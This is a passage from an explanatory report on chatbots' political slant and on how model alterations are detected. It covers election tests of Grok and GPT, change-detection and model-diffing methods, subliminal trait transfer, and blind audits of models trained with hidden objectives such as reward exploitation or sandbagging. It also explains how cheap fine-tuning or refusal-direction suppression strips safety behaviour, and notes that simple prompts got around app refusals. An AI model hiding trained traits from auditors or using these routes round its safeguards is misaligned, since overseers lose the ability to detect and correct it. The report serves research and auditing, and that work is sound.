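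A high share of two-sided answers is also not always a good thing. Gemini gave both sides even when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and it was the only model to offer an argument for conquest. The count also treats all left-leaning answers the same, no matter how close they are to public opinion. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so their answers were well to the left of the public as well as one-sided.

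GPT-5 did fairly well on Anthropic's test, while its successor did very badly on this one. OpenAI may have changed something between versions, but the tests also measure different things. An assistant can be even-handed in helping users argue their views and still express one-sided opinions. For example, it can write an excellent essay against background checks when a user asks for one, yet support the checks when asked what the law should be.

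Grok's answer on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public position, which The Decoder takes as a sign that someone deliberately intervened. That is possible, given what xAI asked of its tutors. But this evidence covers only one topic, and Grok could also have picked up the position from posts on X.

### Convovo asks for a name

The next large comparison gave a very different result for Grok. On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races. They used the API with web search on, gave only the name of the race, and asked about each race three times. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, the prompt required one name and included the instruction "Don't hedge, waffle,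 or list both sides without deciding".

The reported result was that Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended Democrats in 97%. These percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, went through Convovo's published data and gives the counts behind them:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
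| Declined | 313 | 375 |
| Remaining answers | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The 92% figure counts only the answers in which Grok made a choice. As a share of all answers, Grok recommended a Republican 66% of the time and GPT recommended a Democrat 75% of the time. Both models still clearly lean one way, but each also declined to choose in more than a fifth of its answers, despite instructions not to. Wachter and colleagues wanted tests to distinguish a model's lean from its refusals to choose.

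Differences in candidate quality are unlikely to explain the gap, since both models were given the same races and picked the same person in fewer than 10% of them. If one party had fielded better candidates, the models should have agreed much more often.

Convovo also recorded which pages the models used. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. Grok also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT drew more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT searched more for health care and abortion, and Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. The choice of issues can by itself tilt a recommendation, because voters who care most about health care often prefer different candidates from those who care most about immigration.

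Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, found that Grok's searches were fairer in one respect, because it was more likely to look up both candidates, while GPT sometimes looked up only the Democrat. Grok was also more likely to go against its usual side when a Republican faced serious accusations, such as sexual harassment.

When TechCrunch asked what would happen without web search, Parikh reran 30 of the races, supplying the candidates' names. GPT chose the Democrat in 24, the Republican in one, and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Convovo later extended this to all 479 races, and 林 reports that Grok declined all three times in 441 of them, compared with 43 for GPT.

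Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights" and that Grok's depends on its search terms and sources. This is convincing for GPT, because its preference persisted without web search. The conclusion about Grok is less certain, because the new test both removed the search tool and added the names and parties. Declining to recommend a candidate in a current race is also reasonable for a model that can't look anything up, so it doesn't prove that Grok has no preference.

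Even if search does explain Grok's recommendations, it is still unclear why Grok searches the way it does. xAI may have trained Grok to favour certain sources, or instructed it to. Convovo added no system prompt, but each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. These may only describe how to use the search tool, or they may contain political instructions. Outsiders can see what Grok looked up but not why, as was also the case when it searched for Musk's posts in July 2025.

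### Which picture of Grok is right?

Both results could be correct, because the tests differed. The *Post* asked about policies and Convovo asked about people, and a model that favours higher taxes on the wealthy may still recommend a Republican after reading a conservative voter guide. The *Post* let models present both sides, which Convovo told them not to do. xAI could also have retrained Grok between version 4.3, which the *Post* tested, and version 4.7, which Convovo tested. Convovo switched on web search, which is not part of the method that Schaul describes.

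Of these differences, search has the most evidence behind it. Without search, Grok's Republican lean disappeared, and the few candidates it chose in the 30-race test were all Democrats. This fits both the left-leaning answers in the *Post*'s test and the *New York Times* study, in which Grok without its editorial instructions resembled its rivals. The simplest account is that Grok's weights lean slightly left or not very far in either direction, and that its sources and instructions cause most of its conservative slant. Confirming this would require running both versions of Grok on both tasks, with and without search, which neither the *Post* nor Convovo did.

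Older results suggest that the version matters too. In October 2024, *The AI Chatbots Are Rooting for Kamala* (Rowley, 2024) asked five chatbots, including Grok, whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris had the right policies on a range of issues. With only one exception, they chose Harris. A year later, PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) complained that Grok was still recommending Democrats. PJ Media is a conservative outlet and it tested only a handful of ballots, so this is an anecdote. Still, a conservative outlet would probably not make the same complaint about the recommendations Convovo collected.

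A model's sources also depend on the question. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for and cited when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races. They found that Grok cited the *New York Times* especially often, though Convovo's list would suggest otherwise. A model asked to name one candidate may search for endorsements, which partisan groups publish and most newspapers' news pages don't. Neither list necessarily shows which sources Grok normally uses.

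OpenAI's main objection was that hardly anyone uses its models through the API. When Convovo put the same direct question to the consumer apps, both ChatGPT and Grok declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI is right that an API test is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. But other companies build products on the API that may lack the apps' safeguards. Parikh also found that simple prompts got around the apps' refusals and produced mostly the same recommendations as the API test.

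Many voters don't ask chatbots directly for a candidate's name. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him that it shouldn't say how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it gave him a detailed account of the Republican senator's record and much less about her Democratic opponent, who had published little on the subject. Counting refusals would not detect this kind of imbalance, which isn't obviously a bias.

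A better test for such conversations would describe a voter's views to the model and check whether its advice follows them. Miyazaki and Hall took this approach in Japan, where voters choose a party for some of the seats in parliament. They presented invented voters who differed in gender, region and policy views to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and collected 36,300 recommendations among eleven parties. This design lets researchers change one policy view at a time and see which party the model recommends more often. If the model favors a party whatever the voter believes, it has a slant of its own.

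### Do slanted answers change people's minds?

A slant matters much less if users ignore it. Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether they do in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and randomly assigned each one to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. The researchers produced the slant with hidden instructions, without changing the model's weights, which is the method xAI used most often with Grok.

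In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics before and after discussing them with the chatbot. In the other, they played a mayor dividing a budget between areas such as education and public safety, and could revise the budget after talking to the chatbot. In both tasks, people tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when that side was the opposite of their own party's. Participants who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

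The random assignment makes this good evidence that the slant caused the change, which took only a few messages. But the researchers chose topics on which most people had no firm opinion, such as an old wildlife law, and opinions on abortion would probably not shift as much. They also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the effect may have faded within days. Their chatbots were also more openly one-sided than ChatGPT usually is.

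A 2024 study by Potter and colleagues, which Kamal and colleagues cite, also found that simple conversations with language models can influence users' political views. Rafael Batista, who studies the subject at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR about a different risk. A chatbot that tends to flatter users may select material that suits what they already think, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Such a chatbot could harden opinions on both sides without showing a slant on the tests in this section.

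The effect on an election also depends on how many people ask. IBTimes UK cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used chatbots for election information. Of those, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted help deciding how to vote. Sean Westwood, who runs the Dartmouth laboratory behind the *Post*'s questions, told Schaul that both Democrats and Republicans distrust AI on politics and keep it "at arm's length from their votes". But nearly half of Americans use AI for news at least occasionally, so a slant could reach many people who would never ask a chatbot whom to vote for.

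Miyazaki and Thompson, writing nine days after the midterms, thought it uncontroversial that AI had not decided many votes. That is an early impression, and AI's effect on votes would be very hard to measure. It is even harder to measure how slanted answers affect someone who reads them every day for a year, and an experiment that lasts a few minutes can't settle that question.

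## How can one tell that a model has been altered?

Grok's answer to what most threatens western civilisation changed overnight from misinformation to low fertility, and users noticed at once because the two answers were unrelated. Most alterations would be harder to spot. If a model used to argue against background checks for gun sales 30% of the time and now does so 40% of the time, someone who asks once or twice won't notice the change.

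How much an auditor can find out depends on what they can access. Anyone can collect a chatbot's answers, but answers alone show only that something has changed. Someone with the weights can often work out what kind of training changed them. Even the training data, which should be the most informative, may not reveal a trait, because a model can pick one up from data that never mentions it.

### Comparing answers from two dates

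To catch that rise from 30% to 40%, the auditor first has to decide how often the test may be wrong. By convention, it should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and it should notice a real change of this size 80% of the time. The second figure is called the test's power. The number of answers needed from each version of the model is then roughly

2.8² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

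The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84, which corresponds to 80% power. The terms in the first pair of brackets measure how much the answers vary by chance. The auditor therefore needs about 350 answers from each version, before and after the change. With only 100 from each, the test would miss the change about two times in three. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take almost 1,400 from each.

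Somebody also has to label every answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Kröger and Barkett avoid this step with a method that Levin and colleagues had designed to check whether a company was using somebody else's system prompt. It works as follows:

1. The auditor asks the model a few general questions, many times each, and repeats this at a later date.
2. An embedding model turns every answer into a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
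3. The auditor averages the lists from each date and calculates how similar the two averages are.
4. A program shuffles the answers to each question between the two dates at random and recalculates the similarity, many times over.

If the model hasn't changed, an answer's date doesn't matter, and the real batches should look like any random split. The method reports a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as far apart as those of the real batches.

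Kröger and Barkett tested this by editing system prompts. In one experiment, the edited prompts made GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 answer as believers in a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign, without mentioning the theory. The questions were about politics in general, yet the method caught 185 of 186 edits and raised two false alarms in 114 comparisons without an edit. In another experiment, the researchers took Grok 4's published prompt and wrote a version with a conservative Christian outlook. The method gave the right result in all 50 comparisons, but they all used the same edited prompt, so they provide little evidence about subtler changes.

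The method's main weakness is that it is too sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can set it off, so an alarm doesn't mean that the model's politics have changed. The auditor would still have to measure the slant of both batches to find out. An auditor who checks 20 topics every week at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm a week even if the developer has changed nothing.

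Kröger and Barkett tested their method only on prompt edits, but because it uses only the model's answers, it should also detect changes caused by retraining or new search sources. For the same reason, it cannot show which of these caused a change. An auditor can sometimes narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, as Convovo did when it ran Grok without web search and the *New York Times* did when it swapped system prompts. This works only if the provider lets outsiders change these settings, and nobody outside xAI can change them for Grok's replies on X.

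### Is the API still serving the same model?

Businesses that build products on somebody else's model have a similar problem. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites research that found the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months. Companies that host open models may also compress the weights to save money, or fine-tune them, without telling customers.

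Gao, Liang and Guestrin devised a test for such changes in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the original model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the API. If an answer from the original and one from the API match at only 9 on average, the distance between the two models is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the API is serving the original model, all three averages should be about 12 and the distance about zero. Simulations show how large a distance chance alone would produce.

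Gao and colleagues' test typically detected compression or hidden watermarks 77% of the time, using 25 prompts and 10 answers to each. It also detected fine-tuning on material unrelated to the prompts. When they trained a Llama model on 1,000 coding examples and tested it with passages from Wikipedia, the test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the examples. An auditor may therefore be able to detect fine-tuning without guessing its subject.

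In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Those weights served as a fixed reference, but for a closed model like Grok 4, the only reference is an older set of answers from the same company.

Newer methods are cheap enough to run all the time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. It costs an estimated $0.14 a year per service, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. Neither of the two providers they asked about the changes would give details.

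Many APIs don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them by searching for prompts at which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change to the model can then visibly change the mix of answers. The researchers used this method on 131 services.

These tests are most useful for detecting that a model has changed, because a tie between two tokens carries no information about politics. If a test detects a change, the auditor can then collect 700 answers to find out whether the model's opinions moved. The cause would still be uncertain, since, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out, compression, fine-tuning, an added prompt and a different model can all produce a detectable difference. A dishonest provider could also make the change harder to detect by serving the genuine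 model for some requests and a substitute for others.

### Comparing the weights before and after

Someone who has a model's weights from before and after an alteration can run both versions on the same text and compare their internal activity, a method called model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried it on 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained to give risky financial advice or to repeat false facts about baking cakes.

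They fed 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, most of it unrelated to investment or cakes, to each fine-tuned model and to the model it came from. They recorded the activity halfway through each network for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the difference over all the texts.

Minder and colleagues interpreted the difference by adding it to the model's activity on a short neutral prompt and looking at which words became likely. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The researchers also amplified the difference while a model answered everyday requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers that never mentioned them. With the difference amplified, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included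 "a cozy cat coffee".

They then gave these clues to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With the clues and five test prompts, the agent identified the general purpose for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to recover. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent with the clues scored at least 4 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

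The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow training file has the same theme, so a model can predict the file better by keeping that theme active all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from three models, all three got worse at predicting their training text, and two got better at predicting unrelated text.

When the researchers trained on equal amounts of narrow material and unrelated web text, the agent's average score no longer rose above 2. They also found that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, leaves little or no trace. These results suggest that the method would do less well on a commercial chatbot. The researchers warn others against treating narrowly trained models as realistic examples.

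A developer trying to change a model's politics could therefore probably hide the traces just by using a varied training file. The slant might well remain, as it did when Chen and colleagues hid slanted examples in a much larger file.

Model diffing also needs both sets of weights, so no one outside xAI can use it on Grok 3 or Grok 4. R1 1776 would be a good candidate, because anyone with enough hardware can download both Perplexity's version and the DeepSeek original.

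### Measuring one trait during training

A developer worried about a particular change, such as a new round of training making a model more sycophantic, can measure it with persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract one, following the method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*.

For the trait "evil", the researchers write one instruction that asks the model to be evil and another that asks it to be harmless, then put the same questions to it under both. Asked about a neighbour's lost wallet, the evil version recommends taking the cash and returning the wallet empty. A second model scores every answer for how well it shows the intended trait and whether it makes sense, and the researchers discard the failures. They record the internal activity at one layer of the network while the model writes the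 remaining answers, and subtract one average from the other:

persona vector = average activity in evil answers − average activity in harmless answers

Real activity consists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the evil answers average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), the vector is their difference, (4, 0), which points along the first number. A new answer with activity (4, 7) then scores 4 for evil, and one with (2, 9) scores 2. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same for evil and harmless answers.

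To track a trait during training, the developer asks the model the same questions at regular intervals and compares the scores. This works only if the trait's vector keeps its meaning while the weights change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its training. They could extract usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early copies still pushed the finished chat model towards the trait. But the earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, on a scale where 1 means identical, so a developer should extract them again from time to time.

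The same measurement can flag training data before anyone trains on it. For each question, the developer compares the score of the example answer with that of the answer the model would have given on its own. If the examples score much higher for evil, training on them is likely to make the model more evil. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the examples that pushed a model's activity furthest in the evil direction also produced the most evil behaviour after fine-tuning. Answers in the voice of an evil character did this more than answers that were merely wrong. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that combining persona vectors with estimates of how each example would change the weights makes the predictions more accurate.

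A check like this could be useful for files such as Graham and colleagues' economics answers, which look harmless individually. The developer would need a vector for political leaning, and Gurgurov and colleagues' directions for liberal and conservative text suggest that one can be extracted. None of these studies tested whether the check would detect such a file.

The developer also has to know which trait to look for, since a vector for evil would probably not detect a preference for low taxes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes a more general measure, a direction that represents the assistant's normal character. A falling score along this direction would suggest that the model was drifting away from that character, regardless of what it was becoming. The paper presents this kind of monitoring as future work.

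### When the training data looks harmless

The filtered lists of numbers that passed on misalignment are an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love an animal, and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.

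One of Feng and colleagues' experiments used a teacher model with a preference for cats and a student model trained on 25,800 lists. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when trained with the smallest possible LoRA add-on, but only 3% of the time after full fine-tuning on the same lists. This is surprising because developers often limit how far the weights can move in the hope of avoiding side effects, and here doing so made the side effect stronger.

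*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Instructing the teacher to love cats slightly changes which numbers it tends to write, and the change depends on accidents of its weights. A student with the same starting weights has the same links between cats and numbers, so training it to write those numbers also pushes it towards cats. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would be linked to something else.

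This fits the original study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in which the effect appeared only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the effect can also occur without a shared base model. Its experiments used versions of Pythia-160M, a very small open model, that differ in their starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. Comparison students were trained on lists from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every comparison student to name the teacher's animal. The last column shows the typical rise in that probability when this happened.

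| Teacher and student | Beat every comparison student | Typical rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% of runs | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between differently trained models was usually tiny, but in one run it reached 61 points. The shared base model matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way to train a small model from a large one. With that method, Tang and colleagues passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

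*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is probably wrong to argue that subliminal learning is only a quirk of LoRA. In its experiments, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. But when Feng and colleagues adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared, and Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning.

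An auditor could easily miss a change by testing a model without the system prompt used in its training. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with the usual system prompt of the model Qwen in place. In one version of the experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when tested with that prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. Direct questions can also fail to reveal a change. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet still brought up the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers.

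Screening the training data is also difficult. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested ways of finding and removing the examples that pass on a hidden trait. The most effective method looked for the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Auditors need those other teachers for comparison, so they must already have some idea what the hidden trait might be. Methods that estimate each example's influence on the student sometimes prevented much of the transfer by removing as little as 10% of the data, but not consistently.

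An auditor therefore has to check which model wrote the training data as well as what the data contains. Hidden traits are most likely to pass between models when a company trains a new model on the answers of an older one from the same base. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data to stop ChatGPT from mentioning goblins, but a word filter might not remove a habit that passes between models in other ways. Hidden transfer is less plausible for Grok's training on the output of OpenAI's models, because the two companies' models presumably don't share a base. Any opinions that Grok picked up from ChatGPT more likely came from what the answers said.

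### Blind audits

Researchers test such methods with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two games from 2025. In one, run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. In the other, run by Taylor and colleagues, access to only the models' answers was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

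People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the secret, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, some of them political, such as scepticism about regulating AI or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from made-up documents that described it. After each investigation the agent made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

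| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus replies that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a push towards honesty in the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

The three most successful methods need no access to the weights, but they need more control over the text sent to the model than a chat app normally allows. Each also used a helper model to write a wide range of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

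One model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. An auditor would be unlikely to think of pretending to work there. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model often wrote as someone who worked at Anthropic, presumably because its training conversations included many such users. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

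Access to the weights helped much less than in Minder and colleagues' experiment. On average, the five tools for reading or changing internal activity raised the success rate from about 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, and made little difference or did slight harm on the rest. One of these tools, the push towards honesty, did harm because models then confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Some tools were useful in particular cases. For example, with a sparse autoencoder that picked out features related to AI governance, the agent recognised one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using ordinary chat.

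The most likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that Minder and colleagues compared each model with its original, whereas the tools in *AuditBench* used only the altered model. The training also differed. Half of the conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues used to teach a behaviour by example were ordinary, and mixing in ordinary material weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' models. Developers can also train a model in ways that make such audits harder.

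The success rates in *AuditBench* depend on using a small model as the auditor and generously allowing it ten guesses. A stronger agent would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues installed each behaviour deliberately with a short round of fine-tuning, and they expect such behaviours to be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. If so, a slant that a chatbot acquired from many thousands of raters' choices would be harder to find.

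## Why are trained values easy to overturn and hard to set precisely?

David Rozado changed a model's political leanings for less than $300. xAI had about 1,500 tutors, guidance against "woke ideology" and an owner who publicly complained about answers he disliked, yet in September 2025 the version of Grok without editorial instructions still answered political questions much like ChatGPT. Any account of trained values has to explain both results. Researchers have mostly studied how easily values can be removed, and mostly by testing whether models refuse harmful requests, because refusals are easy to count.

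### Ten examples for twenty cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been trained to refuse dangerous requests. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The original safety training had used thousands or millions of examples, but fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction.

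Screening training files for harmful text would not have solved the problem. Ten other examples that contained nothing toxic, and only taught the models to put obedience first, had much the same effect. Even popular instruction datasets not designed to cause harm weakened the models' safety, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite the old, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for one reduces the other.

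Both models are long out of date, and the newer evidence is patchier. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests in models that accept audio from single digits to 87.12% in the worst case. The researchers had filtered the recordings by proximity, presumably to harmful ones.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found much less damage from harmless data. They retrained eight open models on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and for 12 of these they also trained a second copy on the same prompts with good answers. The second copies became hardly more harmful than the original models. Training made only one pass through each dataset, so more passes might have done more damage. Still, harmless data does not reliably damage a model,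 and the effect depends heavily on which data a developer picks.

### How deep does a refusal go?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers an explanation for this fragility. It examines the base and chat versions of Gemma and Llama-2 and finds that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

This is unsurprising given the loss formula for example answers. Suppose an example answer is a refusal that begins "I can't", and the base model gives that opening a 2% probability. The opening then adds 3.9 to the loss. The rest of the refusal is easier to predict, because people who write "I can't" usually go on to decline. If each later token has a probability of 60%, it adds only 0.5. The pressure to change, which is one minus the probability, is 0.98 at the opening and 0.4 afterwards, so most of the early learning goes into the opening.

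The trained model therefore refuses because it nearly always starts with a refusal. It has had much less training on answers that start any other way, and after such a start the dangerous continuation may be about as likely as it was in the base model. A little retraining that changes the opening words can then change the rest of the answer. This would explain why Qi and colleagues' examples of obedience worked without any toxic content.

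Training can make refusals less shallow, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method and measures how strongly it suppresses unsafe text at each of the first 128 tokens of an answer. Total suppression was about three times that of the standard method. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has typically faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

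A model may also detect harm well after it has stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity differs more clearly between harmful and harmless answers as the answers get longer. The difference is strong at the markers that open the assistant's turn and weak at the words of the answer.

### One direction or several?

Refusal also seems to depend on only a small part of a model's internal activity. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identifies one direction in each model's activity, comparable to a persona vector, that controls whether the model refuses. When researchers suppressed this direction, chat models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests.

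If one direction carries most of a behaviour, retraining can remove the behaviour by disturbing only that direction. This helps explain why hobbyists can make "uncensored" models so cheaply. It would also explain why those models could keep the political opinions they learned from ChatGPT, since suppressing refusals doesn't require changing those opinions.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a different direction for each. Safety refusals are more similar to one another than to refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. But steering along any of the directions had a similar effect. The paper concludes that the refusals share a core, with extra features that shape the style of each kind.

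*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, summarises two further corrections. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for recognising harm from the direction for refusing, and found that a model with its refusal suppressed could still recognise a request as harmful.

These results suggest that retraining often breaks the link between recognising harm and declining to help, but leaves the recognition intact. This is a narrower failure than a change of values, and the finding may not apply to political opinions. Gurgurov and colleagues adjusted 256 attention heads to shift one model's politics. Refusal depends almost entirely on a single direction, but nobody has shown the same for political slant.

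### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general reason for the fragility. They argue that a model has "elasticity", a tendency to return to the patterns of its pretraining text when further training disturbs it.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well needs few bits to store it, so a drop in compression means that the model fits the text less well. Ji and colleagues consider a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a little new data, and prove that, under their assumptions,

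loss of fit to alignment data ≈ k × loss of fit to pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset. The ≈ sign hides a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, the new data damages the model's fit to the alignment data on the order of 10,000 times as fast.

Ji and colleagues compare pretraining and alignment training to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the weak spring does almost all the stretching.

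The researchers tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that a model should move back towards its starting point more easily than away from it. They saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on text written by later ones, and later copies on text written by earlier ones. Going backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. But some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, and some text is easier for any model to predict.

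The other prediction, rebound, is that a model with more alignment training will lose it faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen the most safe examples began as the safest, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), more alignment training takes a model further from its stable state, so the pull back towards that state is stronger.

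If this held generally, a developer could not protect a model's values just by training them in more heavily. But the theorem's assumptions differ from real fine-tuning. It assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together, whereas a hobbyist who retrains a chat model uses only the new data. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call the main theoretical limitation of their work. Rebound did grow with model size in their experiments, but the three models compared had between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and no model in the study had more than 13 billion.

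"Rebound" might also be a misleading name, because training on unsafe examples pushes a model towards unsafe answers whether or not pretraining pulls it there. A better test is to compare the retrained model with the pretrained one, as *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) did. On 320 questions about harm, the typical scores of all seven misaligned models differed from the pretrained model's by more than chance would produce. On 1,414 everyday questions, three out of five did.

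The pretrained model's scores still partly predicted which questions would draw misaligned answers. Their average correlation with the misaligned models' scores was about 0.3, accounting for roughly 9% of the variation. The misaligned models had not simply returned to their state before assistant training, although some of the earlier pattern remained.

Elasticity also doesn't explain the effects of editing a system prompt, which doesn't change the weights. It may be relevant to the work of xAI's tutors, because a conservative slant from post-training would also come from a small dataset competing with a very large one. But the same would be true of the progressive slant that critics see in other chatbots, and that slant has been fairly durable.

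### Why a narrow change is harder than a broad one

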